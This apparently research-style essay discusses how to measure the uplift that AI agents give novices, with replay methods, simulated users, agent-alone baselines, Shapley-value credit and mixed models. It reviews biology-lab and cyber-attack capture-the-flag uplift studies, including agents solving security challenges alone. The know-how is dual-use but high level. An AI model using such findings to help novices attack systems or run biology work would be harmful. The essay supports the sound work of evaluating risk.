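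Some changes to the outside world also can't be undone. An agent may have sent an email, used up a one-time code or read a website that has since changed. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated tools with reproducible results. An uplift study could likewise keep its tasks inside a closed environment, though this would make them somewhat less realistic. Recording every response from outside systems works only until an altered run makes a request that wasn't in the original.

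This method also requires many additional actions. About 19 actions remained in the greenhouse session after the saved point, so 40 continuations would take roughly 760 actions, or 19 times as many as the session itself. Testing three interventions this way for each of 30 participants would take 3,600 continuations.

### Simulated users

One way to handle later messages is to have a language model play the novice and respond to what the agent does in each continuation. The simulated user can also repeat a whole task with more or less involvement, which would be hard to ask of a person.

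*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, with 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research planning and bargaining. It runs the same tasks with different levels of human participation. Under full automation, the agent works alone. Under equal partnership, a simulated human answers when the agent asks for information, feedback or permission. At a higher level, the simulated human also volunteers prepared information at a fixed point. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, simulated the human by default, and the five agents tested date from around the same time or earlier.

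Equal partnership raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points over full automation across the agents. The gain was 16.9 points for GPT-4.1 but essentially zero for the weakest agent, which could not use the help.

Wu, Huang and colleagues also report a rescue rate, the share of tasks failed under automation that succeed with a human. It can be misleading alone because it leaves out tasks that succeed under automation but fail with a human. On the 31 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 had a rescue rate of 7.7%, yet its success rate fell from 16.1% alone to 9.7% with the simulated human. The percentages imply that it solved five tasks alone and three with the simulated human. Two of those three were rescues, so it failed four of the five tasks it had solved alone.

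Volunteered help had mixed effects as well. In coding and research, the two areas where an agent can sensibly attempt the task alone, GPT-4.1's results were:

| Human participation | Coding tasks solved | Research tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 13.3% |
| Answers when asked | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Also volunteers information | 63.5% | 70.0% |

When volunteered information was added to answers alone, 27 tasks went from failure to success and 13 went from success to failure. A language model classified seven of those 13 as cases of intervening too early and six as cases of redundant or distracting input. Each task was run only once at each level, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Repeated continuations would be needed to separate chance differences from real effects.

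Wu, Huang and colleagues adapted the tasks so that the user's participation would matter, often by giving the simulated user facts or requirements that the agent lacked. A novice in an uplift study may have no such information. The gains therefore show that agents can use relevant help, but they don't measure how much a novice would help.

The estimated human contribution also depends on which model simulates the human. On a subset of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 15% alone. With four different models playing the human, it solved between 26.7% and 40%, so the estimated contribution ranged from 11.7 to 25 percentage points. The simulated human's personality also affected the results. Three personalities with the same information produced success rates up to 21.8 points apart in coding and 33.4 points apart in research, although the human's share of the steps barely changed.

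Human reviewers checked whether 79 of the scenarios were realistic and workable, with three people rating each one, and 91% passed. The reviewers did not judge whether the simulated users behaved like people, and other studies give reason to doubt that simulated users do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative than people, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the simulator moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Compared with real users, simulations made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

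A model simulating a novice may know far more about the task than a real novice does, and that knowledge can slip into its messages. Before using the model in a replay, researchers should give it logs of real sessions, each cut off just before a novice's message, and check whether it writes a similar message. If it often corrects mistakes that real novices let pass, the replay will lead researchers to credit the novice with the model's knowledge.

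### Learning from a trial that nobody can replay

Physical work can't restart from a saved copy, but a good record can still narrow down where it went wrong. The clearest example is a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, in which an AI chatbot gave advice and the participants did all the hands-on work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with leading chatbots as well. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

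So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its planners had expected 40.4% of the chatbot group and 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. People with chatbots did get further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that chatbots multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

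One explanation for the low completion rates was that novices lacked manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. One task seemed to support this. Participants chose materials and a method, mostly at a computer, and then did the work by hand. In the chatbot group, 60 people requested materials, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the hands-on step looked like the main obstacle.

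*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, is based on participants' notebook records of what they used in their last attempt. Many people whom the original coding had counted as correct had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials and another four had used the right materials with the wrong method, leaving only 29 who could have succeeded at the hands-on step.

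| People in the chatbot group | Original coding | Coding from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Went wrong before the hands-on step | 4 | 31 |
| Could have succeeded at the hands-on step | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 21% | 41% |

The recoding changed no outcomes, but it moved most of the failures to an earlier stage. Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed, 44 failed at the hands-on step according to the original coding, and 17 did according to the notebooks. A request for materials is like an action an agent proposes, while a notebook entry is closer to a record of an action someone carried out.

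The reanalysis did not need a replay to show that the wrong choices mattered, because the task could not be completed with the wrong materials or method, even with perfect handiwork. But as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the hands-on step if they had chosen correctly, so that step's success rate could have been at most 41%. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12.

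The notebooks show where the work went wrong, but not whether a wrong choice came from the chatbot or the participant. To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues read the chat transcripts and found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice. Participants also contributed, since the chatbots did worse when the questions were poor. The reanalysis therefore shifts much of the blame from how the novices carried out the work to the advice they got, but it doesn't fully separate bad answers from bad questions.

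Replay could help with that last question, because a researcher can put a participant's recorded question to a chatbot again, or ask a clearer version of it, without repeating the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poor questions much better. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift, though better answers alone can't show how many of the 31 people would have managed the work by hand.

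## Comparing the novice and agent with the agent alone

Replay tests the novice's messages one at a time, whereas an agent-alone baseline removes the novice from the start. In the greenhouse example, a researcher would give the agent the damaged file and the task brief, run it many times with no further input, and count how often it produced a correct plot. Comparing that success rate with the rate for novices and agents together measures the combined effect of everything the novices did, and it avoids replaying recorded messages in a conversation that has changed. But if novices raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, the comparison wouldn't show which of their messages were responsible.

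### Building a fair baseline

The human should be the only difference between the two conditions, so everything else has to match.

| What to match | How | The risk otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same version and settings | A newer model makes the novices look like a hindrance |
| Tools | Same agent software, permissions and internet access | The agent fails for lack of a tool, and the novices get the credit |
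| Task statement | The novices' brief, word for word | An expert's rewrite brings expertise into the baseline |
| Budget | Same limits on time and computing | Extra computing looks like human skill |
| Attempts | Same number, with the same rule for choosing which result counts | Five tries compete against one |
| Starting state | A fresh copy of every file and computer | The agent builds on an earlier run |
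| Scoring | Same rule, with scorers who don't know the condition | Scorers favor one side |
| Operator | A short written list of permitted replies, with every input logged | Help goes unrecorded |

An agent's success depends heavily on its computing budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models working alone on simulated networks. Performance rose steadily each time the budget was multiplied and showed no sign of leveling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, improved results by up to 59%. A novice who types "keep going" for six hours may therefore raise the success rate without contributing any ideas, because each message lets the agent use more computing. If the agent working alone is stopped at a tenth of the team's budget, the novice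 will get credit for gains that came from the extra computing.

An agent working alone can use more computing in the same amount of time than one working with a novice. In a four-hour session with a novice, the agent may spend two hours waiting, while an agent alone can work for all four. Researchers can run the agent alone for the full four hours and also report its progress at the point when it had used as many tokens as a typical novice session.

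When the agent makes several attempts, the comparison depends on who picks the result. Suppose each run succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others. At least one of five runs will then succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). In a capture-the-flag contest, where the website confirms a correct answer, a script can submit all five results, so the agent alone succeeds 83% of the time. If nothing reveals which result is right, a script that picks at random succeeds only 30% of the time. A novice who always recognized a good result would raise that to 83%, contributing 53 percentage points without advising the agent. A baseline that counts any success among the five would already be 83%, so the comparison would show no contribution from the novice.

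The need for a fresh starting state has also come up in practice. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had already made on a target system, which saved time and money.

The operator might be allowed only to answer "yes" to any request for permission, say "continue" if the agent stops before the budget runs out, and restart a process if it produces no output for ten minutes. The fixed time limit matters because deciding that a program is stuck takes judgment, and novices may be bad at it. Researchers may also have to edit lines in the brief that make sense only to people, such as directions to a desk. They should publish those edits, because it is easy to add a useful hint while making them.

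The baseline also needs repeated runs. One success shows that the agent can do the task, but not how often it succeeds. Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval (0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74).

### The human's marginal contribution

The human's marginal contribution is the team's success rate minus the agent's success rate alone:

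M = T − A

Here T is the success rate of novices working with the agent, and A is the agent-alone baseline. If H is the success rate of the control arm, uplift splits into two parts:

T − H = (A − H) + (T − A)

In the earlier invented example, access to the agent raised the success rate from 10% to 60%. If the agent alone succeeds 20% of the time, replacing the novice with the agent gains 10 points, and adding the novice back gains another 40. If the agent alone succeeds 80% of the time, the replacement gains 70 points, and adding the novice back loses 20. These figures describe changes in the chance of success, not how much of the work each did, since the agent may have carried out every action in both cases.

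The novice's contribution is negative whenever the pair does worse than the agent alone. This can happen without bad advice, since a novice can accept an unfinished result, pick a weaker model or use up the session reading output while the agent waits. A novice can also replace the goal with one that the scoring rule does not reward. A contribution of −20 could come from a few people who gave up early or from many who overruled the agent, and the log helps to tell these cases apart.

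Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so M must lie between −A and 1 − A. If the agent always succeeds alone, M can't be positive, however skilled the novice is, and can only reveal harmful interventions. If the agent never succeeds alone, the novice can't lower the success rate. When A is near the middle of its range, M can reveal both help and harm.

Agent runs are usually cheap and novices are not, which limits how precisely a study can measure M. Suppose 21 of 30 novices succeed with the agent (70%) and the agent alone succeeds in 60 of 100 runs (60%). M is 10 points, with an approximate 95% interval of:

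0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 30 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.10 ± 0.19

The novices might have changed the success rate by anywhere from a 9-point drop to a 29-point rise. Even with unlimited baseline runs, the margin of error would be 16 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 novices.

### Novices, chatbots and biology questions

Zhang and colleagues compared novices using only the internet, novices using the internet and models, and models working alone. The novices attempted eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models could use several from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

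The study combined two experiments. In one, ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The results on these questions therefore come from many answers by only ten people. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned 47 other people with technical backgrounds to a condition, and each person usually did one coding or design task.

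The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large gain, though most answers were wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the 4.16 as a multiple of accuracy.

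Models working alone often did better still. The table shows the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues discuss both scores in detail.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 | −0.239 |
| LAB-Bench (research skills) | 0.422 | 0.605 | −0.183 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | +0.002 |
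| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.278 | 0.107 (average model), 0.211 (best model) | +0.171, +0.067 |

On the molecular biology test, the novices got about half as many questions right as a model did on its own. That difference would put the novices' marginal contribution at −24 percentage points, but the comparison is unfair in several ways.

The scores of 0.492 and 0.605 appear to come from the best model on each test. Novices had to choose a model without knowing the scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular choice, handled only a third of the messages. Researchers could separate the effect of choosing a model from the effect of working with it by weighting each model's score by how often the novices used it. Suppose three models score 60%, 40% and 20% alone and novices use them equally, so the weighted baseline is 40%. Novices who score 45% are then 5 points above that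 baseline but 15 points below the best model.

Other differences put the models at a disadvantage. On the multiple-choice tests, each model answered from a single prompt, while novices could search the web and had up to 90 minutes per question on most tests. This makes the models' lead on two of the tests more striking. The assisted novices also beat human experts on three of the four tests with an expert score, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

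The study also provides little evidence about agents, since participants mainly consulted chatbots. The closest tool to an agent was Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web by itself and writes a report. Participants used it in 37.5% of the tasks done with models. A model answering a single prompt also isn't equivalent to an agent working alone.

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 0.278, higher than the best model's 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But the study used only 18 questions from this test, with one participant per question, so these scores correspond to five correct answers and just under four. An approximate 95% interval for five out of 18 runs from 13% to 51%, which easily includes the best model's score. A few participants also found the questions posted in full online,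 so the researchers stopped collecting data for this test early.

Assisted novices also beat the average model on a long design task, but that comparison is hard to interpret. Participants received the key scientific paper, while the models had to find the literature themselves. Two of the four models declined most or all of the prompts and scored zero for them. On one part of the task, the participants' instructions omitted a section worth three of the ten grading criteria, so participants were graded on seven criteria and the models on all ten.

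On other tests, novices scored lower than the models alone, perhaps because they sometimes replaced a model's right answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that most participants (83%) tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which fits this explanation. But the same pattern would appear if novices deferred more readily on easy questions, which the models were more likely to get right. Comparing each final answer with the answers the models had already given in the chat would help to distinguish these explanations.

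### A live competition between people and agents

Capture-the-flag contests make it easier to give people and agents the same task. Tang and colleagues, at William & Mary and IBM, studied a university contest with 17 new challenges. Of its 95 competitors, 41 joined the study, and 22 of those rated themselves as having little or no skill in the subject. Participants could use a chat assistant based on three Claude models, and the researchers ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges with the same models.

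The participants delegated more than they had expected to. Before the contest, 80% expected to work by trial and error, but the most common approach was to hand over a whole challenge. Less experienced users and lower-scoring teams made broader requests as time went on. Someone who began by asking for a specific command might later ask, "What should I try next?" Higher-scoring teams instead handed over whole challenges early, when there were easy points to collect, and later broke the hard ones into smaller pieces.

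Weak prompting seems to have held novices back. Users with high AI expertise succeeded in 62% of tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for users with low expertise. Experienced users applied recognized prompting techniques far more often and gave the assistant hypotheses, error messages and details of the computer they were using. Novices often left this context out and then pursued a wrong approach for many rounds.

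Prompting skill may explain less of this gap than it appears to. Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by the number of security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so an "AI expert" had also practiced solving security challenges. They also describe novices who repeatedly gave the assistant the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. They report that this worked only 13% of the time, but their appendix defines the 13% as the share of these repeats that ended in failure, so we can't tell from this figure whether repeating the challenge hurt the novices' results.

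At least one participant with no background in the subject instead kept asking the assistant for explanations, used what they learned to set the next task, and solved several challenges. This participant came second among those with no experience and told the researchers that their main limitation was not knowing what to ask.

The agents' results varied enormously:

| Agent software | With Sonnet 4.5 | With Opus 4.1 | With Haiku 3.5 |
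|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 of 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent (built for these contests) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent (built for these contests) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best of the 12 configurations scored 4,900 points and would have taken second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95 in computing.

The 12 configurations solved an average of 5.6 challenges, less than half as many as the best one. The best score is too high a baseline for someone who has to choose a configuration without knowing which will do best. But the average is probably too low, because people don't choose at random. A novice who picked Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 would have had an agent that could solve 11 challenges, while one who picked Opus 4.1, assuming the more expensive model must be better, would have had one that could solve eight.

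Tang and colleagues also selected within configurations, writing six versions of the prompt for Claude Code and reporting the best one. If all six were equally good and every challenge was a coin toss, each version would solve 8.5 challenges on average, but the highest-scoring of the six would solve about 11. The actual advantage from reporting the best version was probably smaller, because some real challenges are almost certain to be solved or almost certain not to be. All the agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge. For Sonnet 4.5, the spending limit rose from $3 to $5 to $10.

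The agents' prompts and design also supplied expertise. The prompts for Claude Code included instructions to follow the usual workflow for these contests, and some included warnings about common problems such as decoy flags. The proprietary agent received only the challenge's description and files and an instruction to solve it, which is what a minimal operator would supply. But its developers, one of the top teams in an earlier contest for AI agents, had designed it to plan far ahead and use ordinary security tools directly.

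The agent-alone baseline should include built-in expertise only if the novices could get it too. If anyone can download the software, the expertise comes with the agent, and both conditions should include it. If the researchers wrote a special prompt that the novices never saw, the baseline includes the researchers' own expertise. A private tool that no novice could obtain shows what agents are capable of, but it is a poor baseline for novices using a public tool.

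Specialized agents don't always do better than general-purpose ones. With the two stronger models, the two agents that researchers had built for these contests did worse than Claude Code, a general-purpose agent. Tang and colleagues attribute this to restrictive tools. *BIABench* (2026), a harmless test of analyzing microscope images, compares six agents running on the same model. General-purpose coding agents matched or beat the agents designed for biology on 14 of 16 tasks. Some of the specialized agents were meant to work with a person, so running them alone may have put them at a disadvantage. In an uplift study, the agent that does best alone may not be the one that does best with a novice.

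The contest's ranking also doesn't measure the human's marginal contribution. The human teams were not using the autonomous agents, and many competitors were outside the study. The human teams differed from the agents in software and time as well as in human involvement, a problem that also affects the CSAW results.

On individual challenges, the comparison depends heavily on the choice of baseline. On one cryptography challenge, 63% of the human teams succeeded, compared with only four of the 12 agent configurations. But those four included the three highest-scoring configurations, so people had an advantage only over the weaker agents. On a logic challenge, 44% of the human teams and 11 of the 12 configurations succeeded.

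Tang and colleagues tested one agent both with and without human help. They asked the developers of the proprietary agent to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time guiding it. With their guidance, the agent solved two of the five, including the one with the graphical program and no display. The score rose from 4,900 to 5,700, enough for first place.

This is good evidence that brief advice from an expert can turn an agent's failure into a success, but the 800 points aren't a clean estimate of M. The developers returned only to failures, so the test could not show where their guidance would have made things worse. The agent also got another attempt, and it might have solved one of the five on a fourth try without help. The people helping were also experienced and knew the agent very well, so the result is weak evidence about novices.

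### RAND's two studies

In a large RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues gave novices and people with more technical skill eight hours to work through three sequences of security challenges. Some participants could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 at the request of UK AISI, and RAND later gave the same challenges to agents.

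The differences between people with and without AI were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest sequence, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder sequences, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences could also be due to chance. The speed comparisons also include only people who finished, and AI access may have affected who finished.

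Novices gained most on the first questions in each sequence. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mix of basic skills and motivation that gets people started, rather than steady improvement throughout.

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of security, and the only human help was with hung processes.

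Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no expertise can now solve all these challenges in less than an hour, provided they can install Claude Code. This is an inference, because no novices took part in the follow-up. The follow-up used newer models than the original trial, replaced the chatbot with an agent, and had the researchers take the novices' place, so comparing the two studies can't show how much each change mattered.

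Tang and colleagues' contest suggests that changing from a chatbot to an agent could matter a lot by itself. The chat assistant and the autonomous agents could use the same models, yet the best agents beat most human teams. Opus 4.1, which RAND's participants used as a chatbot, solved between two and ten of the 17 contest challenges as an agent, depending on the software. But RAND's challenges were different, so we can't tell how Opus 4.1 would have done on them as an agent.

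I find the inference about novices plausible but incomplete. The follow-up suggests that A is now close to 1 on these challenges, so a novice who installed the agent, pasted in the task and restarted the agent when it hung should usually succeed. But T is still unknown. Real novices might fail to install the agent, mistake a slow process for a stuck one, or interrupt a run that was going well. They can do little to raise the success rate of an agent that nearly always succeeds alone, but they could lower it to 90% or 50%.

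For the same reason, repeating the trial with these challenges and this agent would show almost nothing about what a skilled or attentive novice can add. Sperisen and colleagues recommend harder tests in which active defenders respond to the attack. Such tests would also make a human contribution easier to measure, as long as the agent alone sometimes fails.

### The missing trial

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned novices to work with an agent or with ordinary tools and also run the same agent alone. Companies may have run one privately or reported one deep in a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cyber evaluations in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compare models with one another, which helps show what an agent can do, but they don't include novices. UK AISI also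 tested agents working alone on simulated networks, and the human trial it commissioned from RAND used chatbots rather than agents.

Schachner and Wachter followed a student who worked with an agent, but she was a single case, and they compared her only with people who had no agent.

A robot experiment shows the same gap in a harmless setting. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, were randomly split into two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude took about half as long as the other team and got further. Ilie, Freeman and Troy's *Project Fetch* (2026) returned to the tasks with a newer model, Opus 4.7. According to Benzinga, the model finished every step that either human team had completed, and was at least ten times faster, but struggled to guide the ball precisely.

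The tenfold difference reflects both the benefit of removing the people and about nine months of progress in the models. To separate the two, Anthropic would also need to test non-experts working with Opus 4.7. If these teams were slower than the model alone but better at guiding the ball, the people would have reduced speed and improved performance on the final task, and a single score for the whole experiment could hide both effects.

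Adding an agent-alone baseline to a trial of novices and agents would often cost little. At RAND's price of under $20 for the full set of challenges, 100 repetitions would cost less than $2,000. Zhang and colleagues paid their technical participants $50 an hour, so $2,000 would pay for about three people to do a 13-hour task.

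## Telling a necessary human from a replaceable one

Every successful session needed an operator, someone or something to start it, even if the agent then worked alone. This doesn't show that the session needed a particular person, because the result could have been the same whoever started it.

A researcher dividing the credit for a success between the human and the agent can confuse these two claims without noticing, and the mistake can change the answer severalfold.

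### Dividing the credit

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time in random order, and that each gets credit for the change when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. A human and an agent can join in only two orders, so the formulas are short:

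φ_H = ½ [v(H) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(HA) − v(A)]

φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(HA) − v(H)]

Here φ_H is the human's credit and φ_A is the agent's. The success rates are v(H) for the human alone, v(A) for the agent alone and v(HA) for the two together. The success rate with nobody working on the task, v(∅), is 0. In the human's formula, the first bracket is what the human adds when joining first, and the second is what the human adds when joining after the agent.

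Suppose the human alone succeeds 5% of the time, the agent with a minimal operator 60%, and the team 70%. Then:

φ_H = ½ (0.05 − 0) + ½ (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.075

φ_A = ½ (0.60 − 0) + ½ (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.625

The two credits add up to the team's success rate of 0.70. Shapley values always add up to the team's total, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. The agent gets more than eight times as much credit as the human.

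Suppose another researcher objects that the agent can't do anything alone, since somebody has to start it, and sets v(A) to 0. The same formula gives the human 0.375 and the agent 0.325.

| What "agent alone" means | v(A) | Human's credit | Agent's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimal operator starts it | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.625 |
| Nobody starts it | 0 | 0.375 | 0.325 |

In the second row, the human's credit is five times as large and exceeds the agent's. The extra 0.30 is the credit for starting the run. The novices typed the same messages and the agent took the same actions in both cases.

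Setting v(A) to 0 is right if the question is whether the success needed an operator of some kind. But it misleads readers who take 0.375 as a sign that the novice's own input was valuable, because anyone who pasted in the brief would have received most of that credit.

The formula can show this if the researcher adds the possible replacements to the group. Suppose v(A) is still 0, but a script can also start the agent and get it to 60%. Adding the script to a novice and agent who are already working together changes nothing. The three members can join in six orders, and the novice's average credit over them falls to 0.175. More scripts reduce it further.

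| Scripts available | Novice's credit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 0.080 |
| Unlimited | 0.075 |

The novice gets credit for the whole 0.70 only when the novice joins after the agent and before any script. That happens in half of the possible orders with no scripts, in one-sixth with one script, and almost never with many. With unlimited scripts, the novice's credit returns to 0.075, the value obtained by allowing a minimal operator. Commands that start an agent are easy to copy, so the bottom rows of the table are more realistic than the top rows.

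Even 0.075 does not measure how replaceable the novice is, because half of the formula depends on how well the human does alone. Suppose a more skilled human succeeds 15% of the time alone, while the agent and the team both succeed 60% of the time. This human's credit is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0, which is also 0.075. But a script would do just as well in this human's place, whereas replacing the novice in the original example would lower the team's success rate by 10 percentage points. The human's marginal contribution, v(HA) − v(A), distinguishes the two cases, which have the same Shapley value.

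Sometimes v(A) is close to 0 because the AI can't do the task. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave business consultants data science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT could not solve independently. The trial had 573 participants. Those with access to ChatGPT and training in using it scored higher than the control group on three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. A script that pasted in the task would have failed, so the consultants contributed something. Because ChatGPT was a chatbot, part of that contribution may have been carrying out its answers.

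### Replaceable by whom?

Whether a person is replaceable depends on who is available to replace them. In the greenhouse session, the human was essential but easy to replace with another person. The novice told the agent that 03/04 meant 3 April, which a script could not have done because the date order wasn't in the brief. But most people in Britain or India would read the date that way, so another novice from either country might well have noticed the same mistake.

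To measure replaceability, researchers have to change the operator while keeping the task and the agent the same. A minimal operator runs the agent many times, and then different novices do. If the researchers also want to know whether skill matters, some experienced people should run it too. They need both the novices' average and the spread between them.

| Script's success rate | Novices' average | Spread between novices | Likely explanation |
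|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Small | The novices are triggers |
| 60% | 60% | Large | Some novices help and others hinder |
| 45% | 90% | Small | The agent needs something that any of these novices can supply |
| 45% | 70% | Large | Success depends on which novice the agent gets |

The third row is the easiest to misread. A researcher who measured only the spread would find that novices performed equally well and might conclude that the human didn't matter, even though removing the human would halve the success rate.

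Each novice should do several tasks, and several novices should do each task. Otherwise a person who happened to get the hard task looks like a poor operator. The researcher should also assign the tasks at random, since people who choose their own will choose ones that suit them. The LessWrong forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests a similar design for tracking new coding agents, in which two or three software engineers try each task in a fixed set of perhaps 50. It stresses the importance of swapping the engineers around. That design averages out differences between engineers to better estimate how fast people work with each new model, whereas an attribution study also aims to measure those differences.

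A novice can't usefully repeat a task, because the second attempt benefits from the first. The comparison therefore needs a statistical model that can combine results from different people on different tasks.

### A model with people, tasks and AI models

Let p be the chance that person i succeeds on task j with AI model k. A simple model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + β_k + u_i + v_j

The left side is the log-odds of success. Effects can be added on this scale without pushing a probability below 0 or above 1. The term μ is the log-odds for a typical person on a typical task with a chosen reference model. The term β_k is how much better or worse AI model k does than the reference, u_i is how much person i raises or lowers the chance of success compared with other operators, and v_j is how easy task j is.

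Statisticians call this a mixed model because it mixes two kinds of term. The researcher wants to compare these specific AI models, so each gets its own fixed number. The people and tasks are samples from larger pools, so the researcher assumes that the u_i follow a bell curve around 0 with variance σ_u², and that the v_j follow another with variance σ_v². The script isn't a sample from a pool of people, so its runs need a separate fixed term for "no novice".

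The number that matters for replaceability among novices is σ_u, the square root of the variance between people. If it is 0, any novice would do as well as any other. For larger values, it helps to translate the number back into success rates. If the typical novice succeeds 70% of the time on a typical task, about two thirds of novices fall within these ranges:

| σ_u | Range of success rates |
|---|---|
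| 0 | 70% for everyone |
| 0.3 | 63–76% |
| 1.0 | 46–86% |
| 1.44 | 36–91% |

Comparing σ_u² with σ_v² shows whether it matters more who runs the agent or what the task is. This version of the model doesn't allow for a person suiting one task and not another, as happened with the greenhouse dates. A term for each pairing of person and task would capture this, but only if people repeated tasks or did several of the same kind.

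A handful of novices is too few for a useful estimate of σ_u. Even if a study measured the ability of five novices perfectly and estimated σ_u at 0.5, the 95% interval would run from 0.30 to 1.44. At 0.30, novices are nearly interchangeable, while at 1.44 some succeed nine times in ten and others about one time in three. With 30 novices, the interval narrows to between 0.40 and 0.67.

Real studies do much worse than this because they record successes and failures rather than abilities. If each novice does only one session, it is impossible to estimate the variance between people. Seven successes among ten novices could mean that everyone has a 70% chance of success, or that seven always succeed and three always fail.

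Recording several sessions per person would help, but chance can still look like a difference in ability. Suppose five equally good novices each do four tasks, with a 70% chance of success on each task. In about 64% of such studies, at least one novice will succeed on all four tasks while another succeeds on two or fewer. Someone reading those logs would probably find reasons why the first was a better operator. With small samples, it is also common to make the opposite mistake and miss real differences between people. Software for fitting mixed models often estimates the variance between people as exactly 0 when there are few of them, which is a sign of too little data and doesn't prove that they were interchangeable.

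### Ability alone and ability with AI

Being good at a task and being good at getting an AI to do it may be different abilities. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) presents a method for separating them and applies it to data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a chatbot.

Their method extends item response theory, a set of models that test designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. Getting a hard question right is then better evidence of ability than getting an easy one right. A simplified version of the extension has two equations:

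Alone: log-odds of a right answer = θ_i − b_j

With AI model k: log-odds of a right answer = κ_i + g_k − b_j

Question j has difficulty b_j, and AI model k provides a general benefit g_k. Person i has two abilities, θ_i for working alone and κ_i for working with AI. If κ_i equaled θ_i for everyone, one ability per person would be enough to explain both sets of answers, and AI would raise everyone's log-odds by the same amount. The researcher can test whether the second ability is needed by fitting the statistical model with one ability per person and then with two, and comparing how well each version predicts held-out answers.

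The version with two abilities is clearly better, by 50.9 on a logarithmic scale (standard error 10.2), according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with better theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and don't know, did better with AI but not alone. The researchers suggest that the skill lies in inferring what the AI is missing and explaining it. People with low solo ability gained the most from AI, but those with high solo ability still had the best results overall.

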